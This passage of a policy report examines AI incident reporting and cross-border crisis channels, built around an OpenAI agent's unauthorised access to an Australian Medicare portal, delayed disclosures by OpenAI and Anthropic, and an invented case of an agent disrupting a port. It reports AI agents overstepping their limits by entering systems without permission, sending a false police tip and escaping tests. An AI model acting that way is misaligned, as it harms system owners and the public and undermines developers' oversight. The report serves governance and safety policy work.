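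The other dispute is about whether the agent wrote anything to the server. Albanese said it had written files. OpenAI's published account did not confirm this in September, and a forensic investigation was under way. But the email, which became public later, shows that OpenAI had told Services Australia two weeks before Albanese spoke that the model was able to "create and read back a small test file on the server". The agent therefore wrote at least one file, but whether it wrote others is still unresolved.

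Both sides say they have found no evidence that the agent reached personal records. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review also found no sign that the agent had taken passwords, deleted data or set up lasting access. The portal holds little sensitive information. Albanese described its contents as statistics on matters such as spending, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

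### OpenAI's explanation and the government's review

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of it. OpenAI also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force to respond to incidents. On 6 October, Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. He said the company had waited to speak to the affected organisations because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

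A wish for more facts could explain some of the 29 days, but not why the company used a public tip-off inbox when it could have telephoned Services Australia or contacted the government's cyber agencies. Kwon acknowledged this too, and said OpenAI would use several official channels in future.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), together with the security and AI agencies, led a review of the government's conduct. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also finds that the government had good procedures for malicious cyberattacks but none suited to this kind of accident. Technical staff weren't sure how new the incident was, so nobody considered its wider implications early on.

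The review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its users' or developers' intentions) as well as cyber incidents. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but this one commits the government only to considering a reporting duty. There is no reporting rule or starting date yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The AI bill promised for early 2027 could supply both. Until then, companies decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

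Anthropic has had a similar problem. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Three days later, on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In July, one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. The company and the police were in the same country, so distance and diplomacy cannot have caused the delay.

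### How an escalation threshold works

An escalation threshold is a condition that, when met, requires someone to report an incident to a higher level or to another country. A treaty could say, for example, "A developer that learns that its AI agent has entered a government's computer system without permission must tell that country's cyber agency within 72 hours." This rule has the five parts that any such rule needs.

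- **Definition.** The rule covers AI agents in government systems, so an agent in a hospital's or a bank's system would be outside it.
- **Trigger.** Entry without permission starts the duty, even if nothing was damaged.
- **Duty-holder.** The developer must report, because it may be the only party that knows.
- **Deadline.** The developer has 72 hours from the moment it learns of the entry, rather than from the entry itself.
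- **Recipient.** The report goes to a named agency, so it cannot lie unread in a general inbox.

Each part of the invented rule can fail separately. If the reporting deadline runs from the event, a developer that discovers a breach two months later is already in default. Counting from discovery avoids this, but a developer that never checks its logs would then never have to report. The rule also doesn't specify who must have "learned" of a breach, and a junior engineer may see the log weeks before the legal department does.

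### Testing thresholds on ten incidents

Lawmakers have written several such rules without checking whether they would work. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They collected reporting rules from public health, nuclear safety, finance, cyber security and AI law, drew up 27 possible criteria, and reduced them to eight. The eight criteria form a flowchart with three outcomes: escalate (governments need to coordinate), alert (governments should share information or offer help) and discard (no international response is needed).

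The Medicare breach was not one of their test cases, but it is possible to run it through the criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a cause? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, for instance for military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Depends on what "control" means |
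| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? | Probably, given the other Australian websites |
| 5. Harm | Has harm occurred, and is it at one of the top two of five levels? | No sign of severe harm |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment need international coordination? | Partly; only Australia could repair the server |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
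| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that matters elsewhere? | Yes |

The breach would most likely lead to an alert, because it revealed a danger to other countries without doing severe harm. An agent that breaks into a government server is plainly not doing what its developer wants, but the developer can probably still switch it off. If "loss of control" in criterion 3 includes such an agent, the framework requires immediate escalation instead of an alert.

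Gomez and colleagues applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

One of the five was a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. One of the two alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which act as passwords for software. One of the discarded cases, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, was dropped because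 nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

#### Four blind spots

The exercise also exposed four weaknesses in existing rules, mainly the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers. One is that most of their reporting triggers require confirmed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may see the theft but not what the thieves do with the copy, so it has nothing to report until the copy causes harm, and perhaps not even then. Under the World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, a government must report even a single case of smallpox.

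The same laws also treat incidents individually. In early 2026, users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would score 4 or 5. European financial rules address this by requiring banks to add up computer incidents with the same root cause. Applied to OpenAI, such a rule would treat the Australian breaches as one incident with several victims.

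Developers cannot apply some reporting thresholds quickly. Under the AI Act, a developer may have to judge whether an incident infringes laws that protect fundamental rights, which could take a court years to decide. SB 53's thresholds are clear but very high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's financial rules, which use several moderate figures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption, and losses of €100,000.

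The last weakness concerns continuous harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no single event to report, and a reporting trigger that is met every day provides no useful information. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers measure a normal rate and report unusual rises, as banks do with fraud. Developers would need to agree on what to count, which they have not done.

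#### How far to trust the test

Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who wrote the criteria also chose the cases and judged the outcomes. They acknowledge that others might have judged differently. The deepfake case was rated "escalate" because the team assessed the images together, although it did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's measurable definitions. The same is true of the case about ChatGPT users' mental health, so both outcomes depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the rule.

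A more serious gap is that the test provides little evidence about false alarms. All ten incidents were notable enough to be documented. A real reporting system would receive many events that nobody has heard of, and the study cannot show how many of those would be wrongly sent on under the criteria.

The proposal to use the criteria internationally does not independently confirm the study, because it comes from the same project at the research organisation Arcadia Impact and has the same lead author. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue that governments should first establish who can see each stage of an incident. A developer has the logs, but some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists found them. Gomez and Machado also propose that developers share data in a common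 format, so that someone could notice the same failure in several companies' models. Their essay concentrates on definitions and triggers, and does not specify which body would receive an escalated report or how soon.

### Which trigger would have fired

The Medicare case makes it possible to compare three kinds of trigger on known dates:

| Trigger | Would it have fired? | When OpenAI would have had to act |
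|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Probably not | Never, on present evidence |
| Unauthorised conduct | Yes | From 12 August at the latest |
| Effect across a border | Yes | From 12 August at the latest |

A harm trigger fails here because the incident caused so little harm. The agent took no personal records that anyone knows of, and it interrupted no service. A broad definition of harm might include the cost of the forensic investigation, but the Australian government had no such cost until OpenAI's email arrived, so the trigger would have applied only after the warning it was supposed to produce.

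A trigger based on unauthorised conduct would have worked much better. OpenAI's logs showed that the agent had made a foreign server run its commands, and the company needed no information from Australia to see that this was wrong. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have received the warning by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If OpenAI had monitored its agents live, it might have sent the warning in June.

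A cross-border effect is just as easy to establish, since the server was in Australia's government domain. But if this were the only trigger, a report would be required whenever an American agent opened a foreign web page. Unauthorised conduct would therefore trigger the duty to report, and the cross-border effect would be more useful for deciding which government should receive the report, based on where the affected system is located.

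Lawmakers would still have to define "unauthorised". The Medicare portal answers queries from anyone, so the agent's access was permitted until it sent instructions that the server should have refused. The agent had also tried and failed to get non-public data from the health institute that morning. A failed attempt would be reportable only if the rule covered near misses. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends covering them.

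GovAI also recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Medicare agent was not a product, and no customer had asked it to do anything, so a rule that applied only to AI systems on the market would have missed the breach.

California, OpenAI's home state, has already had a similar case. According to GovAI, officials there said that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities of the attack but made no official report in California.

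### Eighty-three days against the legal deadlines

Cyber laws in the region give organisations hours or days to report an incident. India's 2022 rules give them six hours after they notice it. Singapore gives the owners of critical computer systems two hours, and South Korea gives online service providers 24 hours. In Australia, operators of critical infrastructure have 12 hours if an incident has a significant impact on an essential service, and 72 hours if the impact is less serious.

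These time limits start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so it is fairer to OpenAI to compare them with the 29 days from 12 August than with 83 days, which is more than 300 times India's limit. Twenty-nine days is still almost ten times Australia's longer limit and nearly twice the 15 days that SB 53 gives developers after they discover a reportable incident.

Services Australia was also slow to respond. A 72-hour limit starting when its staff found the email would have expired on 14 September, the day they began checking whether the flaw was real. The National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it five days later.

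These cyber laws require the organisation whose systems are affected to report, so a shorter deadline in any of them would not have helped. Services Australia did not know that it had anything to report. OpenAI knew, but it didn't own or operate the portal. The laws are designed for intrusions by criminals or spies, who will not report themselves. An AI developer whose agent breaks in by accident is a new kind of intruder. It has a registered address, complete logs and some interest in staying on good terms with the government concerned, so it makes sense to require it to report, which none of these laws does.

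National reporting duties also don't require anyone to inform other countries. A company in Mumbai reports to India's CERT, which can decide whether to tell anyone in Colombo or Dhaka. A regional arrangement could require the receiving agency to pass on any report that concerns another country's systems. It could also set a separate deadline for doing so, since the hours the agency takes further delay the neighbour's response.

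### Objections to a wider duty to report

Officials could receive more reports than they can read. By early October OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with misaligned agents, and it was still searching for more. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using its own models on around 7,000 specialised chips to read much of it. Incidents involving other developers' agents would add to the total, and a broad reporting trigger that included failed attempts could multiply it.

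The objection supports sorting reports more than it supports having fewer of them. A hundred or so organisations, spread over many countries and several months, is a manageable number. If OpenAI had grouped incidents with the same cause, Australia would have received one report listing five websites. Governments could also ask for only basic facts at first, such as the time, the affected system and what the agent did, and request more detail only for serious cases. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was about that long, and the problem was that it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

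The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, at least to publishing reports immediately. OpenAI's email described an unrepaired flaw that gave access to a government server. A confidential notice keeps such details from other attackers. Services Australia was already strengthening the portal on 14 September, ten days before the public heard about it.

A government that learns of an embarrassing breach through a confidential notice may keep it secret. A rule could let the affected government delay publication for a fixed period, say 30 days. A notice can also be useful without exposing company secrets. The email to Services Australia explained what to repair without revealing how OpenAI had trained the model or what else the model could do. A developer should be able to send the same kind of notice to the Vietnamese or Chinese government.

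Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. After OpenAI came forward, the Australian government began considering whether the breach had broken the law, and some experts called for charges. The review also led to work on options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Kwon said the company had delayed in order to gather facts, and there is no evidence that it feared prosecution. But lawyers at other companies who saw what happened to OpenAI might well advise waiting.

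A legal duty to report changes that advice, because silence then becomes an offence as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Sydney hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They risk little by saying so while the terms are unknown, but they do have a reason to mean it. A company that reports voluntarily looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, and requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage.

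A reporting duty cannot easily make companies look for incidents. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of old runs. If it had not, Services Australia would probably still not know about it, and OpenAI would have avoided the apology, the hearing and the calls for prosecution. Developers whose records are too poor for such a search are the safest from these consequences. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that the developers who see most of the early signs have the least incentive to report them.

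GovAI's brief proposes specifying which data developers must keep, so that an investigator can later establish what an agent did and whether the company should have noticed. It also proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and frankly. Similarly, under international aviation rules, investigators examine near misses to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame.

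Safe harbours could conflict with the Australian review's call for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". A company could abuse the protection by reporting promptly, changing nothing and reporting again the next month. Victims might also resent the protection. If an agent had deleted patients' records, few Australians would have accepted that a prompt report settled the matter.

These concerns justify a narrow safe harbour rather than none. It could cover penalties for the incident itself but not compensation to victims, and it could lapse if the company failed to fix the cause. It should also require prompt reporting, because most of the official criticism of OpenAI was about how late and how casually it gave notice. If the safe harbour covered reports made within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had until 15 August to qualify.

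## Technical response teams and government crisis channels

In the Asia-Pacific, the person who can act on an incident report is usually an engineer at a national computer emergency response team (CERT), who can ask a company to disconnect a server. Occasionally it is a minister, who has to decide whether another country has attacked. CERT engineers have sent warnings across the region's borders for more than twenty years. Governments have only just begun to arrange how they would warn one another about AI, and the arrangement between the United States and China was still mostly a promise in late November 2026.

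### How CERTs pass on a warning

If Japan's main CERT, JPCERT/CC, finds that a server in Thailand is attacking a Japanese manufacturer, it sends its Thai counterpart the server's internet address, the time of the attack and perhaps a sample of the malicious code. The Thai team works out which company hosts the server and asks that company to disconnect it. A colour code on the message tells recipients how widely they may share it. Recipients may not pass on a message marked red, but anyone may publish one marked clear.

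APCERT, the regional association, dates from 2003 and has more than 30 member teams, with JPCERT/CC as its secretariat. Members name emergency contacts, and several host sensors for TSUBAME, a Japanese project that records suspicious traffic so that teams can see a new attack spreading. ASEAN opened its own Regional CERT in Singapore in October 2024, and Singapore promised up to US$10.1 million over ten years to run it. The Regional CERT shares information and organises training and exercises, while national teams still handle incidents.

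More than 20 teams took part in APCERT's annual drill in August 2024. The scenario was an attack by an advanced persistent threat group, meaning skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. In APCERT's drills, teams analyse malicious code, notify the victims and work with counterparts abroad to shut down the attackers' servers. Because APCERT admits teams from both mainland China and Taiwan, engineers from the two sides can practise on the same scenario.

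Singapore has also run a yearly drill for ASEAN's CERTs since 2006, and the 2024 theme was attackers who use AI. Both exercises were about attackers, and neither required a team to find the company behind a misbehaving agent and persuade that company to stop it.

Outside such drills, most CERTs depend on persuasion. JPCERT/CC is a private non-profit that can ask a Japanese company for help but cannot compel it. India's national CERT can demand information from companies, and its 2022 rules require them to keep logs for 180 days. Singapore's cyber security commissioner can also require organisations to cooperate with an investigation. These powers are of little use against a company with no presence in the country. If a team in Dhaka needs a server in Singapore disconnected, it has to rely on the goodwill of the team in Singapore.

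### What an AI incident adds

In an ordinary intrusion, the internet address is a good lead because it identifies a machine that the attackers control, but an AI agent's address may identify only a rented server. The CERT can't tell from the address which model is running, who gave the instructions or what else the agent is doing. The model's developer may have all of this in its logs, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. If the developer runs the model itself, it can also stop the agent everywhere at once.

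AI also makes the malware samples that CERTs exchange less useful. Teams often identify a malicious program by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. An agent can write a new program for each target, so a fingerprint taken in Bangkok may match nothing in Kuala Lumpur. A description of the flaw the agent exploited would still help, as would the text of any planted instruction that misled the agent. CERTs routinely share information about software flaws but have much less practice sharing prompts.

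When the agent runs on a copy of an open-weight model, there may be no developer who can stop it. The CERTs then have to find and disconnect the servers one by one, as they would with any other attack.

Cyber agencies have started to prepare for these differences. In November 2023, agencies from Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined British and American agencies in publishing guidelines for secure AI development, but these deal mainly with how to build and run a system safely. In June 2024 the US cyber security agency, CISA, held a tabletop exercise on an AI incident with AI companies taking part. An APCERT drill could also simulate an AI incident and include AI companies. This would be a small addition because there are so few frontier laboratories, and a CERT that had practised with their security teams would at least know whom to contact in a real incident.

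### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Engineers can stop an intrusion without knowing who is responsible, but a government that suspects a foreign state has to decide how to respond. The danger of misjudgment is greatest between the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers and already suspect each other of cyberattacks. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, the traffic would come from American servers, and officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect American intelligence first.

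President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and afterwards both governments announced that they would set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that the site ChinaTechNews republished, quotes both texts:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
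| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the United States and China had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is probably only one of vocabulary, but it could still cause trouble because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to avoid reporting a mistake by an ordinary AI agent could argue that no superintelligence was involved.

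Finance and trade officials prepared the agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to Berkowitz. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a statement by China's commerce ministry that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during the eighth round of those talks. American and Chinese diplomats had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second session followed. The trade talks take place more regularly, which should help. But a collapse of the tariff truce could end the AI channel too, and trade negotiators would not be the ones to recognise an escaped AI agent.

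The summit also produced a separate military track. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with an AI-controlled drone would presumably be handled through the military track and an accident with a company's AI agent through the new channel, although the same model could be behind both.

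#### What Bessent described

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* explains that either government would be able to notify the other quickly when its own models were involved. Having the developer's country send the warning suits containment, since that country will often know about the incident first.

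Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither.

As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. Berkowitz had pointed out the lack of criteria for incidents more than seven weeks earlier. Chinese officials evidently knew about the gaps too. A source close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

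The commentary usefully lists those questions. The two countries would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The last question is the hardest because no court could punish either country for staying silent. The most likely penalty is that the other side stops reporting as well.

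Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a voice in the talks. China's foreign ministry made a similar point on 28 September, saying it was willing to continue the dialogue but the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither statement includes a way for a third country to receive a warning sent between Washington and Beijing.

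#### Whether the November dialogue took place

There is no public sign that the US-China AI dialogue session planned for November took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next session as planned for that month and reported no meeting. The governments may have met quietly in the last days of November, but neither is known to have published a result.

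Presidents Trump and Xi talked in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports.

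Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed more specifically that a human must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule covers military conduct and would not help anyone report a civilian accident.

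Presidents don't settle an incident channel's staffing rotas or reporting deadlines at a summit, and no account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that Trump and Xi tried. The White House could still, in theory, count their conversation as the exchange it had promised "by November". The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The channel will exist only as an agreement until their officials settle how to staff it and how quickly incidents must be reported.

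### Designing a line that somebody answers

The most detailed public design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body with four functions. The example of the escaped agent in the Chinese power company illustrates what each function would do.

1. *Shared definitions and categories of risks and incidents.* Officials would already have agreed whether an unauthorised entry that damages nothing is an incident.
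2. *Routine exchange of information on risks, incidents and domestic rules.* The Chinese side would know that American companies test agents in isolated environments and that such isolation has failed before.
3. *Procedures for notifying the other side.* The American government would know which office in Beijing to warn, and in what form.
4. *Consultation and review afterwards.* Engineers from both countries would compare what happened and change the procedure if the warning came late.

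A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cyber security specialists, both military and civilian. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world to existing defence channels.

Washington and Beijing already have embassies and several telephone links, so a new line needs a justification. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack common criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a shared idea of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. He points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. A dedicated AI line would let specialists explain an accident to their counterparts, whereas a call on the defence ministers' line might itself alarm the recipients.

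#### The record of unanswered calls

Past crises give little reason to expect Beijing to answer calls during a crisis. In April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. A direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but American diplomats spent many hours trying to reach any senior Chinese official. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

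Smaller countries have had the same experience. In August 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at Philippine boats in the South China Sea, and officials in Manila said they tried for hours to reach China's foreign ministry on a hotline set up for incidents at sea.

The 2023 refusal was a political decision, so better equipment would not have helped. Some Chinese officials and scholars think the United States would take more risks near China if it could always telephone afterwards. This objection is weaker for AI accidents, because a hotline doesn't lead an American company to let an agent escape, and Chinese developers' agents could escape too.

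There is also a direct precedent in cyber security. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for problems with requests for help. The dialogue had met three times by the end of 2016. Its successor under the first Trump administration met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed.

#### The case for regular contact

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that talking has to become routine before a crisis. Godek and Elmgren agree, and find that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow and both sides see a practical or strategic benefit. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two navies and air forces discuss safety at sea.

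That agreement's history partly supports them. It survived the 2001 collision and is still in use after more than 25 years. But China missed a scheduled meeting in December 2020, and in August 2022 it cancelled the talks in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, after a gap during one of the tensest periods in the relationship.

India and Pakistan have a stronger habit of using their crisis channel, a hotline on which officers in their military operations directorates talk regularly. In May 2025, after four days of fighting, the heads of those directorates arranged a ceasefire in a call. Yet when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not used the line to warn it. India acknowledged the accident two days later, having preferred to wait even though regular contact had made it easy to call.

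An AI channel would face that second problem more often than the first, because most of its messages would be admissions of error. Written notices may therefore work better than a telephone line. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have had centres, staffed day and night, that send each other notices of missile launches in a fixed format. No senior official has to answer, and sending a routine form is less embarrassing than calling. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still send launch notices under an older agreement.

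Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests a similarly modest start, with countries sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. He warns that distrust could hold back even that. A monthly test message would be a reasonable first step, since it would at least show whether the recipients were reading their messages.

### A channel for Southeast Asia

Even if the US-China channel begins to work, ten or more governments in the region will not be on it. Suppose a Chinese developer discovers that its agents have broken into servers in the United States, Malaysia and Vietnam. The Chinese government could warn the United States within an hour but have no obligation to warn Malaysia or Vietnam. China and the United States might even agree to keep the incident quiet. The main argument for a separate Southeast Asian channel is that the region relies on models from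 both countries but has no agreed way of hearing from either when a model fails.

The other argument is that companies in Southeast Asia often use the same cloud regions and software, so a failure in Thailand can be an early sign of one in Laos. As with joint testing, the region's 11 governments could also send a developer a single request.

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works on AI governance in the region, has taken up crisis diplomacy, meaning how governments contact one another, establish facts and avoid blaming the wrong party in an emergency. A non-profit can bring officials together to rehearse an incident before their governments have agreed on anything, so that they know whom to call in a real one. But it can't send a warning in a government's name or oblige a ministry to answer.

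Sceptics reply that ASEAN has neither the mandate nor the staff to run such a channel. Its members guard their sovereignty, and its Regional CERT coordinates without giving orders. The ASEAN AI Safety Network, the obvious home for a channel, did not yet formally exist in July 2026. Even a small channel would be hard to staff. Keeping one desk occupied for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and at least five once holidays and sickness are included. If the desk also needs an engineer on duty who can read an AI agent's logs, that number doubles.

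ASEAN's experience with smoke from forest fires partly supports the sceptics. The members signed an agreement on cross-border haze in 2002, but Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, ratified it only in 2014, and severe haze returned the following year. The warnings, however, work fairly well. A meteorological centre in Singapore monitors fires by satellite and alerts members when smoke is likely to cross a border, so they don't have to wait for the country with the fires to report them. Satellites cannot detect AI agents, so an ASEAN desk would have to depend on developers, cloud companies and CERTs for its information.

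The sceptics' objection to a new institution with powers of its own is sound, but it applies less to adding AI to existing arrangements. ASEAN's CERTs have contact lists and a building in Singapore, and its defence ministers have a direct link for emergencies. Governments could each name one official for AI incidents, add the main developers' security teams to the CERT list, and agree to share any warning one member receives with all the others. This would need a decision by the digital ministers but no treaty, and most of the staff needed are already in place.

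### An agent from A, a cloud in C and a port in B

The following incident is invented. Country B is an ASEAN member with a large container port. A developer in country A, outside ASEAN, is testing an AI agent on servers rented from a cloud provider in country C, B's neighbour. The developer has told the agent to collect shipping data. At 8 pm on a Friday, the agent breaks into the port's booking system and sends it so many requests that lorries can no longer collect their containers.

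| Hours after the start | What B knows | Whom B can call | What the call can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bookings are failing; the port suspects a fault | The port's software supplier | A check for ordinary faults |
| 2 | Logs show commands from servers in C | B's own CERT | Help with blocking the addresses |
| 3 | The addresses belong to a cloud provider | The provider's abuse desk; C's CERT, through APCERT or ASEAN contacts | The provider may suspend the customer; C's CERT can press it to look at the complaint |
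| 8 | The traffic has stopped, then resumed from servers elsewhere | C's CERT again | The customer's name, if the provider and C's law allow it |
| 14 | The customer is an AI developer in A | The developer's security team; A's CERT | The developer can stop the agent everywhere |
| 24 | Ministers are asking whether A has attacked | B's embassy in A; A's contact in the UN directory | A statement that it was an accident, if A has found out |
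| 72 | The agent has stopped, but nobody in B knows what it took | The developer; A's authorities, through a formal legal request | The logs, at once if the developer agrees, or after months |

The UN directory opened in May 2024 with more than 100 participating countries. It lists a diplomatic and a technical contact for each country in case of a serious cyber incident. An official in B could reasonably use it, even though it was not designed for AI, because a computer in another country is disrupting B's port.

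These times are optimistic because they assume that B has a capable CERT, that the provider reads complaints on a Friday night and that C's CERT knows whom to contact at that hour. Every call before hour 14 is about the servers rather than the agent. Blocking addresses in hour 2 and suspending the account a few hours later both help, but an agent that has obtained passwords for other machines can continue running from those. Two other organisations must agree to pass on a name before B can reach the only party able to stop the agent completely.

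The US-China channel would not change any of these calls. Even if A were the United States, B could not use the channel, and the American government might learn of the incident from B's embassy. The ASEAN Regional CERT could help from about hour 3 by warning ports in other member states that run the same booking software, but it could not compel the provider in C or the developer in A to act.

The sequence would be much shorter if the developer were monitoring its agent. If an alarm went off in A at 8.10 pm, the developer could shut the agent down by 8.30 and call B's CERT soon afterwards. The port would lose half an hour of bookings, and B's ministers would hear about the accident after it had ended. No law in the region currently requires the developer to make that call, and it might not know the CERT's number.

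If the agent used an open-weight model that a small company in A had installed, the call at hour 14 would go to that company, which might have no security team and be closed until Monday. B would then have to rely on A's CERT to find someone who could get into the office.

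## What undersea cable repair shows

The owner of a broken undersea cable also needs help from companies and officials in several countries, but usually knows in advance whom to call. Ships carried out 204 cable repairs worldwide in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* (2026), a record of a talk by Kent Bressie, legal adviser to the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), the industry's main body. Fishing gear and anchors cause about 70 per cent of the damage. The Asia-Pacific has a lot of experience with repairs, since more than 40 per cent of them take place there, according to ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026).

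### One fault, from break to repair

The Indigo-West cable between Perth and Singapore failed on 3 December 2025. GSL, a network company that uses the cable, posted updates for its customers in *Indigo-West Submarine Cable System Fault (Perth to Singapore)* (2025).

Engineers first located the fault by sending pulses of light into the fibre and timing the reflections. The damage was about 725 kilometres from Singapore, between two of the amplifiers that boost the signal. GSL's traffic had already switched automatically to other routes, so its Australian customers could still reach Southeast Asia and Europe, but with longer delays.

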